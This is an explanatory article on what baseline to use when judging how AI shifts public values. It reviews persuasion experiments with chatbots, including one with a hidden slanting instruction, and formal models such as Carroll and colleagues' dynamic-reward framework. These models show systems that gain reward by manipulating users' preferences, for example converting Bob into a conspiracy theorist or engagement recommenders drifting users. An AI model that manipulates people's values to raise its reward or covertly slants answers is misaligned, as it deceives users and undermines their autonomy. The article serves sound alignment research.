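# Choosing a baseline for collective values when AI influences them

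## What is a baseline for collective values, and why is one needed?

A baseline for collective values is a record or estimate of a population's values that researchers compare with the same population's current values. Researchers need one because developers try to build AI systems that act on what the public values, while people form some of their values when talking with those systems. Anyone who wants to say how far AI has changed public values, or whether the change was acceptable, has to specify what they are comparing current values with.

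Collective values are what a population holds to be good, right or important, as revealed by surveys, votes or structured discussions among citizens. They include views on single questions, such as whether the state should guarantee everyone an income, and wider commitments, such as how much to value privacy relative to safety. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or would want. An alignment target is the set of values or preferences that developers build an AI system to follow.

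Developers can incorporate public values into an alignment target in several ways. The most common is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a chatbot's answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to score answers by predicting these choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Developers can also write principles and have a model judge answers against them, a method that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists alongside human feedback. Or they can ask a sample of citizens to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then train it on the rules that win broad support.

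*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that human feedback does not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste. Raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had to consider whether each answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and the training method then merged their judgments into a single number. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on aligning AI with human values for rarely defining values.

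An AI system's actions may also alter the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift." For instance, widespread interaction with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to accept ones that act on their own. Successful alignment could speed this up. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), users are more likely to trust a system that closely matches their values, and so more likely to let it shape those values. Yet *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that much of the alignment literature still treats preferences as stable and external to the system. If a company surveys the public every year and trains its next chatbot on the results, last year's chatbot will have partly influenced this year's answers, and the survey alone cannot show how much.

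### Compared with what?

The claim "AI changed public values" is incomplete until someone says what those values are being compared with. Formal models of influence include the comparison in their definitions, but people usually leave it unstated in public argument, even though the choice of comparison can determine whether the claim is true.

Here is an invented example. In 2021, 40% of a country's adults supported a four-day working week. Today 55% do. Researchers propose four reference points:

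| Reference point (all figures invented) | Support | Gap to today's 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 survey | 40% | 15 points |
| The trend from before 2022, carried forward to today | 46% | 9 points |
| An estimate of the same society without AI | 48% | 7 points |
| Citizens who deliberate without AI | 52% | 3 points |

The 15-point estimate of AI's effect includes the whole rise in support since 2021, even any part caused by elections, price rises or changes in the labour market. The 9-point estimate rests on the assumption that support, which was already climbing before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, would have kept climbing at the same rate without AI. The 7-point estimate rests on the view that other events, perhaps a recession, would have lifted support two points above that trend with or without chatbots.

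These are competing estimates of how much of the rise AI caused, and at most one of them is right. The 3-point gap concerns endorsement instead. It is the difference between the public's current view and the view citizens reach after hearing the arguments and discussing them with no AI system to inform, moderate or summarise.

The two questions can have different answers, and AI's share of the change can be larger or smaller than the gap in endorsement. If the last two rows are accurate, AI caused 7 points of the rise, but the deliberating citizens still end up 4 points above the society without AI. People would therefore reach much of the change AI caused on their own by thinking it over. If the deliberating citizens instead settled at 44%, the gap in endorsement would grow to 11 points while AI's share stayed at 7, so some of what the citizens reject would have come from ordinary social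 change.

Even the right baseline would give only a net figure. A seven-point difference could mean that AI won over 7% of adults and put off nobody, or that it won over 12% and put off 5%. There is also sampling error. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about three points either way, which is as large as the smallest gap in the table.

### What a baseline is for

People ask a baseline to do three different jobs, and they often do not say which one they have in mind.

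One use of a baseline is to measure how AI has changed collective values. This is a task for social science, and it requires the best available estimate of how those values would have developed without AI's influence, whether or not anyone likes the result.

Another purpose of a baseline is to judge whether a change in values was legitimate, meaning that the new values have full authority. On most accounts, a voter who changes sides after reading accurate figures about productivity has changed legitimately, even if a chatbot supplied the figures, but one who changes sides because a company secretly told its chatbot to slant every answer has a grievance. Both voters count equally towards the 7 points, so measuring what caused a change is not enough to judge whether it was legitimate.

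The remaining use of a baseline is to set the values that AI systems should follow. For example, a developer might want its assistant to defer to majority opinion on the four-day week. Most people do not support the policy if the baseline is the 2021 survey, the old trend or the society without AI, but most do if it is the deliberating citizens or today's poll. The developer's choice of baseline therefore determines whether the assistant should support the policy.

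The same baseline need not serve all three purposes. A hypothetical society without AI may be the right baseline for measuring AI's effect on values but a weak basis for governing a chatbot, because its members lack whatever real people have learned in the meantime.

Three questions apply to each candidate baseline: whether it is independent of AI influence, whether anyone can know it, and why it should have authority over people who now think differently. Independence matters because a baseline that AI has already shifted will understate the change. Authority hardly matters for measuring what AI caused, but it matters a great deal for setting a target. The 2021 survey is largely independent of AI influence and easy to look up, but its authority over people today needs an argument. The values of the society without AI are hard to know because nobody can poll it.

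AI's influence is also harder to study than that of older media, whose output is preserved in archives. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, note that chatbot answers vary from person to person and from week to week, and that many vanish when the user closes the page. Researchers cannot find out now how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then, so part of the record of AI's influence since 2022 is permanently lost.

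### How much influence is there?

If AI had little effect on public opinion, the choice of baseline would matter mainly to philosophers. Estimates of how many people get news and political information from chatbots vary widely with how the question is worded. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39% had used it to understand politics at least rarely. In April, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% of US adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

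Surveys that ask narrower questions find much smaller shares. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults use chatbots to get news. In October, three weeks before congressional elections, Pew found that 8% used them for election information, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Two in five of that 8%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

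*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across dozens of countries. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, though only 1% of people overall call AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

So the audience is a large minority of people. The best-known evidence of what a chatbot can do to them comes from experiments on voters that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. Participants rated their candidate preference from 0 to 100 before and after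 exchanging three rounds of messages with the chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to what the participant cared about.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points. The effect was larger among people who initially favoured the other candidate, though published accounts give different figures. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3 and almost 4 points for the same two groups. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements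 in earlier presidential campaigns.

The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), where opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The effects also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect remained a month later. Such persistent effects, which outlast their cause, matter most for collective values. Still, the American conversations made people only somewhat warmer towards a candidate they opposed and seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News.

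*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Britain, across 707 political issues. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. The biggest gains in persuasiveness came from how developers trained and instructed the models, and the same methods made the models less accurate.

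### The case for small effects

In all these studies, the participants had agreed to a political conversation with a machine that was trying to persuade them. Most people seldom have such conversations. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will continue to consume little political news however common AI becomes, and that it will remain difficult to change opinions durably at scale. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. They worry more that states that control AI development will build their preferred narratives into the technology.

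The strongest evidence on this side is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. (Velez also co-wrote the Nyhan paper.) The researchers built a chatbot platform, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

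The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum, these shifts would correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote, respectively.

The subject came up rarely, which explains part of the difference. The chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. Openings are also rare in real use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations in late September 2026. But rarity doesn't explain all of the difference, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as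 those with the fewest, and their views changed no more. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets seems to do little to change people's minds.

This is good evidence that a company could not easily swing one political issue by secretly editing its chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about collective values in general. When Velez and colleagues paid the same people to discuss social media, a chatbot instructed to present it favourably moved their attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slant can have a lasting effect when the subject comes up, and users raise many subjects that no election survey would include as political issues.

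The experiment also has its own baseline, which is the ordinary chatbot that the comparison groups used for the same eight weeks. The figure of 0.034 is therefore the effect of a hidden instruction beyond any effect of an ordinary chatbot. If the unmodified chatbot had shifted users in all three groups towards the same view by the same amount, that shift would have cancelled out of the result.

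## How does a formal model define influence relative to a baseline?

Formal models define AI influence as the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. This baseline is stricter than the one in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where the comparison groups also used a chatbot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the idea, and papers published in 2026 build on it.

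### The model

Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a machine that makes a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the machine acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a score. Designers look for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. The standard version has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, because the score should reflect what a person wants and people change their minds. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

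- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for a state of the person's mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the machine.
- A is the set of actions open to the machine.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ, taken at step t, leads to a particular next state of the world and of the person's mind.
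- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

An action can therefore change the person along with the world, and the person may score the same step differently before and after the change.

One of the actions amounts to doing nothing, and a system that always takes it follows the inaction policy. A person's θ can still change under this policy, for instance through friendships or the news. The path it takes is a sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and Carroll and colleagues call the probabilities of all the possible paths the "natural reward evolution". A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

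P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

"Natural" here means only "without this system", so a natural change may still be unhealthy or shaped by other pressures. Any difference between the two sides counts as influence, even if it is small, the person welcomes it, or nobody designed the system to cause it. Even a system built to act at random would influence people if its actions happened to change them.

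When the definition is applied to the overall shares of opinion in a population, it does not capture equal numbers of people switching sides in opposite directions, because their changes cancel out, as they would in any net figure.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as what one would infer about the person then, using the best available technique for learning preferences. This is a problem in practice because existing techniques do not separate values from passing moods or mistaken beliefs, so a change in either may look like a change in the person's values.

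### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. The two Bobs score the system's actions very differently:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
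|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

No policy scores best in both rows, so someone has to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for whose scores count.

The real-time reward objective scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, adding up R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all the steps. Over two steps, doing nothing beats showing conspiracy theories every time, by 20 points to 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes, because he then gives 100 points per step instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues think this objective most closely matches recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time,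 since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Concluding from these numbers that Bob really is better off assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. It also invites what Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting. Natural Bob could raise his objection from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, and influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in return. In another of their examples, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 before the change, then 25 and 20 after it. Both selves prefer inaction, but influencing the person at every step except the last maximizes the objective, because the changed person scores everything higher.

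The initial reward objective uses only θ₀, the person's state of mind at the start, which makes it a frozen baseline. It protects natural Bob because it keeps using his score of −100 for every conspiracy theory for as long as the system runs. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record his preferences, the objective keeps him one. If he later returned to his natural views by chance, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Recording his preferences again periodically may not help, because influenced Bob will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

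The natural-shifts objective tries to avoid lock-in by letting the baseline move. At each step it uses the scores of the person Bob would have been by then under inaction. Where several states of mind are possible, it weights their scores by their probabilities:

total score = the sum, over every step t and every θ, of P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

If Bob starts out natural, he would have stayed natural under inaction, so the system leaves him alone. If he starts out influenced, the result depends on how the system plans. Under inaction he would be influenced at the first step and natural afterwards, so influenced Bob scores the first action and natural Bob scores the rest. The best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once, for 100 points, and then stop. A system that sticks to this plan stops influencing him after one step.

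Many systems, however, make a new plan at every step. Bob is still influenced after the first step, so each new plan also begins with conspiracy theories, an outcome Carroll and colleagues report in an appendix. A counterfactual baseline frees Bob permanently only if its starting point stays fixed. The same is true for collective values. If developers recalculate "what people would have valued without AI" from the current public each time they release a model, the baseline will include the effects of every earlier model.

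Scoring outcomes by baseline values also doesn't keep people's values at the baseline. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he was a poet he would dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. If the assistant did nothing, he would keep his ambition and write nothing. The initial reward and natural-shifts objectives therefore both use the ambitious Derek's scores, and both favour pushing him into a life that makes him miserable. A developer who trained a chatbot to serve the values of a society without AI could have the same problem, since serving those values might involve changing them.

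### When the numbers are the same but the verdict is not

Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once energised. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think it fine to nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the scores can give both answers.

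The model can show that influence took place, but judging whether the influence was acceptable requires a standard from outside the model. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Another of the eight objectives treats one state of mind as correct, much as coherent extrapolated volition does with the values people would hold if they knew more and thought faster. This objective works only if someone can say which state of mind is correct.

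Carroll and colleagues propose a way round the question, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every state of mind the person could reach scores it at least as highly as inaction. Writing EU(π; θ) for the total score that θ would expect to give policy π, the condition is:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ in Θ

This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Cook Taylor, teacher Taylor and undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade Taylor to take either job.

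Bob's natural and influenced selves never agree. Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction 30 points but gives −80 to showing him a single conspiracy theory, so his scores rule out every policy except inaction. Influenced Bob would give inaction −300, but his objection has no effect because other policies are judged against inaction. The condition therefore favours the status quo. It also gets harder to satisfy as the number of possible states of mind grows. This is a serious problem for a whole public, some of whom could come to hold almost any view.

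*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, objects that a rule of this kind makes alignment trivial, since inaction always passes. This is slightly unfair, because Carroll and colleagues add a second condition, which excludes any policy if another passing policy is better for one self and no worse for the others. In Taylor's case, this condition excludes inaction. But the practical worry is sound. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will be the only policy to pass in many settings, and suggest that designers in that position should ask whether to build the system at all.

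### Stand-ins for doing nothing

The model depends on a definition of inaction, but many real systems have no obvious one. A news feed has to show something to work at all, so an empty feed is not a sensible choice. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

An earlier paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), had already suggested substitutes. It calls parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to write down what they should be like, and it gives political beliefs as one example. Its method scores each action as if the delicate part had followed its natural course whatever the system did, so the system gains nothing by changing it.

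In the paper's example, a robot is sent to get ice cream, and a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 if the robot first pushes the person into a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in. A robot that scores every plan as if the person were still on the path takes the long way, because under that scoring the short path earns nothing. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot does take the short path. More worryingly, it also does so if it knocks the person in by accident. By analogy, a system with no incentive to change people's values could still benefit from changes it had caused unintentionally.

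The method needs an estimate of the natural course, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three. Each has a close match among the reference points for the invented four-day-week poll:

| Stand-in | How designers obtain it | Closest match in the four-day-week example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Choose a default policy they trust and simulate how preferences would develop under it | The estimate for the same society without AI (48%) |
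| State baseline | Apply a rule for how preferences usually change, without modelling any policy | The trend from before 2022, carried forward (46%) |
| Fixed state | Hold preferences at a recorded value | The 2021 survey (40%) |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to show how a different history would have gone. A state baseline requires only knowledge of how preferences tend to move. A fixed state requires only a record of that state, and it works when little would have changed anyway. Whichever baseline they choose, designers have to make sure the system's actions cannot affect the estimate, because otherwise the system could gain by moving the baseline.

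Farquhar and colleagues tested all three stand-ins on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users click according to their preferences, become more loyal when they click, and grow more interested in the topics they see. The training procedure periodically replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which ordinarily favours recommenders that make their users more predictable. All three stand-ins slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more, and none meaningfully reduced the recommendations' accuracy.

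None of them stopped the drift, though. Even random recommendations moved users' preferences, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see more. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore does not necessarily remove the influence. The result also casts doubt on the policy baseline, because the default policy that defined "natural" preferences in this simulation was a random recommender, which itself changes preferences.

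### A random feed as the natural baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) builds its method around a random recommender. In the paper's ideal definition, natural change is how a person would change if they could see all the available content, take it in and choose freely how to develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the method approximates natural change with a random feed, whose main merit is that no algorithm steers it.

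They simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. In two regions, around 80 and 270 degrees, users choose less erratically, so a recommender can earn more engagement by moving them there. The users also tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement and nothing else. A second also earned points when its choices suited the user's initial preferences, and when they suited the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed. All three terms had equal weight. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated users:

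| Score | Engagement only | With the two baseline terms |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by the user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same choices, by the user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same choices, by preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised recommender drew users into one region of the circle. By the end, it was serving content that they would earlier have found worthless and would not have come to like with a random feed. The penalised recommender kept users much closer to both reference points.

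The jump in the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. The score is the sum of the three terms that the penalised recommender learned to maximise, so an increase was close to guaranteed. The drop in engagement is more informative. It is about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

The researchers obtained these figures by training the recommenders directly on the simulated users. In practice, a company would first have to learn a model of its users from their past behaviour. When the researchers did this using 10,000 simulated histories, the pattern held, with combined scores of 3.36 and 15.52. These results are evidence that the method can work where its assumptions are true, but not of how much real recommenders change real people. The researchers say they set up the simulation so that a recommender would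 benefit from manipulation.

Another weakness of the random feed as a baseline is that users' preferences drift under it too, in this simulation towards the opposite region from the one the engagement-seeking recommender favoured. The penalty therefore moves users partly towards the preferences that random content would have given them, and it is hard to see why those preferences should have any authority. The problem is worse for chatbots, which have no obvious equivalent of a random feed. A chatbot that answered at random would be useless, and nobody would treat what its users came to believe as their natural views.

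### The same problem in research on side effects

Researchers who study side effects also had to choose a baseline. A side effect is a change that a robot or program causes while pursuing some other goal, for example by breaking a vase as it crosses a room. To penalise side effects, designers have to choose a state of the world to compare the actual one with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared three such baselines, each of which has a counterpart in models of changing values.

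With a starting-state baseline, designers compare the world with how it was before the machine began. This penalises every change, including those that people make, so the machine has a reason to prevent them. The initial reward objective has a similar fault when it leads the machine to keep someone from changing their mind.

An inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had never acted. The natural reward evolution is the same kind of baseline for a person's values. A machine penalized for departing from an inaction baseline can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work. A robot that has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may put it back on the belt, because without the robot the vase would have broken. Similarly, a chatbot that has corrected a user's false belief could return the user to the baseline by restoring that belief.

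With stepwise inaction, the designers compare each action only with doing nothing at that step, so the robot has no reason to put the vase back. But the baseline then includes everything the robot did earlier, much as it does when Bob's system makes a new plan at every step. This is a serious flaw when effects persist. If a chatbot persuades a voter on Monday and the new opinion lasts without further persuasion, a comparison that starts on Tuesday counts the opinion as the voter's own.

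In 2020, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied a related problem, in which machines learn what people want while already acting among them, and so could influence what they learn. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, the machine's actions must not be able to have this influence. One way to meet this requirement is to use a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the machine had not acted. A company that trains chatbots on public opinion would similarly learn from the opinions people would have given if its chatbots did not exist. This would prevent last year's chatbot from affecting what the company learns this year, but nobody can carry out a survey of those opinions.

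### From one person to a society

Bob, Derek and Taylor are individuals, but Carroll and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that their model "seems easily adaptable" to groups. The changing reward function would then represent a group's combined preferences, and developers would in effect learn the preferences of society. They think this might suit norms and rights better than a model of single people does, though they mention it only briefly. The notation would be easy to adapt, but someone would still have to decide how to combine millions of people's preferences into one θ, and what it would mean for an AI system to do nothing to a whole society.

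Two papers from 2026 take the model further. *Constructive Alignment* replaces the yes-or-no definition of influence with a budget. Under its "bounded influence" constraint, designers choose a baseline policy π₀ and measure the gap between the average preferences that people would hold under the AI's policy and under π₀:

gap(t) = distance between average θₜ under π and average θₜ under π₀

The constraint limits the sum of the gaps over all steps to a budget B, and the gap at any single step to a maximum δ. It allows some influence, since some is unavoidable. Because the gaps are added up, an effect uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. If each step is a week, a two-point shift that lasts ten weeks uses 20 points of the budget, while a five-point shift that disappears after a week uses 5.

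The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could cover the whole permitted distance in one step. The formula also compares averages, so opposite effects cancel out. If a system were equally likely to push a person ten points in either direction, the formula would measure a shift of zero, although Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence.

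Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of π₀ open. They suggest minimal intervention for some purposes and, in education, the effect a human tutor would have. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The budget therefore measures distance from a reference point that someone else has to justify. A company that picked a very persuasive π₀ could stay within the budget while changing its users a great deal.

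*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Social conditions keep changing, and people adjust their values to fit them. Each assistant learns its user's values as a moving average of their past values and pulls the user towards that average. The baseline is a "free user" whom no AI influences.

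For one user with one assistant, the paper derives how far the user's values end up behind conditions that change at a steady speed v:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user adapts unaided. With the default values from the paper's simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), an assistant that never promotes a view of its own leaves the user 40 steps behind, twice the 20-step lag of a free user (α = 0).

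Whether anyone would notice the assistant's influence depends on the baseline. The assisted user is strongly influenced compared with the free user, but has changed less than the free user since an old survey. A snapshot baseline would therefore make the assistant look like the safer option, even though an assistant can influence people by keeping their values as they were. Whether that influence is harmful is a separate question. The paper measures benefit by how well people's values fit their social environment, but acknowledges that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

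In an extension of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so the free user is no longer a baseline unaffected by AI. If institutions and people adapt to each other equally quickly, society as a whole changes without AI at half the speed that outside forces such as new technology would otherwise set. With assistants at the default settings, it changes at a third of the speed those forces would set. Someone who had never used an assistant would still adjust to the slower institutions, so comparing users with non-users in that society would miss part of AI's effect on both.

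## What would a society without AI mean as a reference point?

The no-AI counterfactual is the set of values a society would hold now if specified AI systems had never been deployed. It applies the inaction policy of the formal models to a whole population. In the four-day-week example, the figure under this counterfactual was 48%.

A society without AI is an attractive reference point mainly because it matches what people ordinarily mean by influence. Someone who says that a newspaper swung an election means that the result would have been different without the newspaper. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) likewise defines AI as causing a decision if the person would have decided differently without it. Suppose a doctor reads a scan with the help of AI and misses a cancer. The AI caused the mistake if she would have found the cancer unaided, but not if she would have missed it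 anyway, even if the AI's advice was equally bad in both cases.

Comparing society with how it would be without AI helps distinguish the views that AI spread from those it only repeated. If millions of people hear a chatbot praise the four-day week, but all of them would have come to support it anyway, the chatbot has not changed public support.

Values in a society without AI would still have changed since 2022 because of elections, recessions and new voters, so researchers who use this baseline do not attribute every change since then to AI. They can also detect AI's influence when values seem to have changed little. In the Google DeepMind model, for example, personal assistants slowed people's adjustment to new conditions.

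All this depends on what "without AI" means. In the doctor's case the meaning is obvious, because the same doctor could look at the same scan with the software turned off. For a society, someone has to decide which systems to remove, from what date, and what people would use instead.

### Which AI, and what instead?

Ranking algorithms influenced what people read before chatbots did. Twitter began ranking its main feed by algorithm in 2016, and search engines were ranking pages long before that. If researchers remove only chatbots, recommender systems still choose much of what people read. If they remove recommender systems too, they have to imagine a decade of politics, including a pandemic, with different social media. Removing only chatbots makes the baseline easier to estimate but leaves more of AI's influence in it. A late starting date has the same drawback, because earlier systems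 have already affected the baseline.

Deciding what would replace AI is even harder. Without a chatbot, a person curious about immigration policy might search the web, read Wikipedia, ask a friend or lose interest. Experiments give very different results depending on which alternative they compare AI with.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI and Wikipedia summaries of historical events affect readers' opinions. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, from a liberal viewpoint, or from a conservative viewpoint. The AI summaries were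 factually accurate but differed in framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already hold firm views about them. He also suggested that small effects might build up over many uses, though Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in seven weekly surveys during their hidden-persuasion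 experiment.

Everyone in the Wikipedia experiment read something, so its baseline is the Wikipedia summaries. The experiment could not detect whether those summaries also influenced readers. The tenth of a point is therefore the difference between two influences, one of which is older text written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used web search as the alternative to AI and found almost no difference in what people learned. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine that had no AI features. The other two topics showed how much people's answers changed without research. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced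 belief in false ones, by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Chatbots and search differed by only 0.02.

Political opinions followed the same pattern. Research made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 on the same scale, and again the two tools differed by 0.02. So the chatbots moved people's opinions compared with no research, but hardly at all compared with a search engine. But the plausible range for the difference between the tools runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so a moderate gap could have gone unnoticed.

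Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with two alternatives in one experiment. In August 2025, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a human advocate make the case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and others watched a video unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with the unrelated video, and the advocate raised it by 13.5, so the chatbots' advantage over a human campaign was 6.8 points. Even that may overstate what is special about AI, because the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and took more of people's time than the advocate's video did.

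| AI source and outcome | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o history summary (opinion from 1 to 5, higher is more liberal) | Wikipedia summary | +0.10 |
| | GPT-4o summary with a liberal slant | −0.10 |
| | GPT-4o summary with a conservative slant | +0.21 |
| Research with a chatbot (shift towards progressive opinions, model scale) | No research | about +0.23 |
| | Web search | +0.02 |
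| Chatbot arguing for lower tuition fees (share in favour) | Unrelated video | +20.3 points |
| | Human campaign video | +6.8 points |

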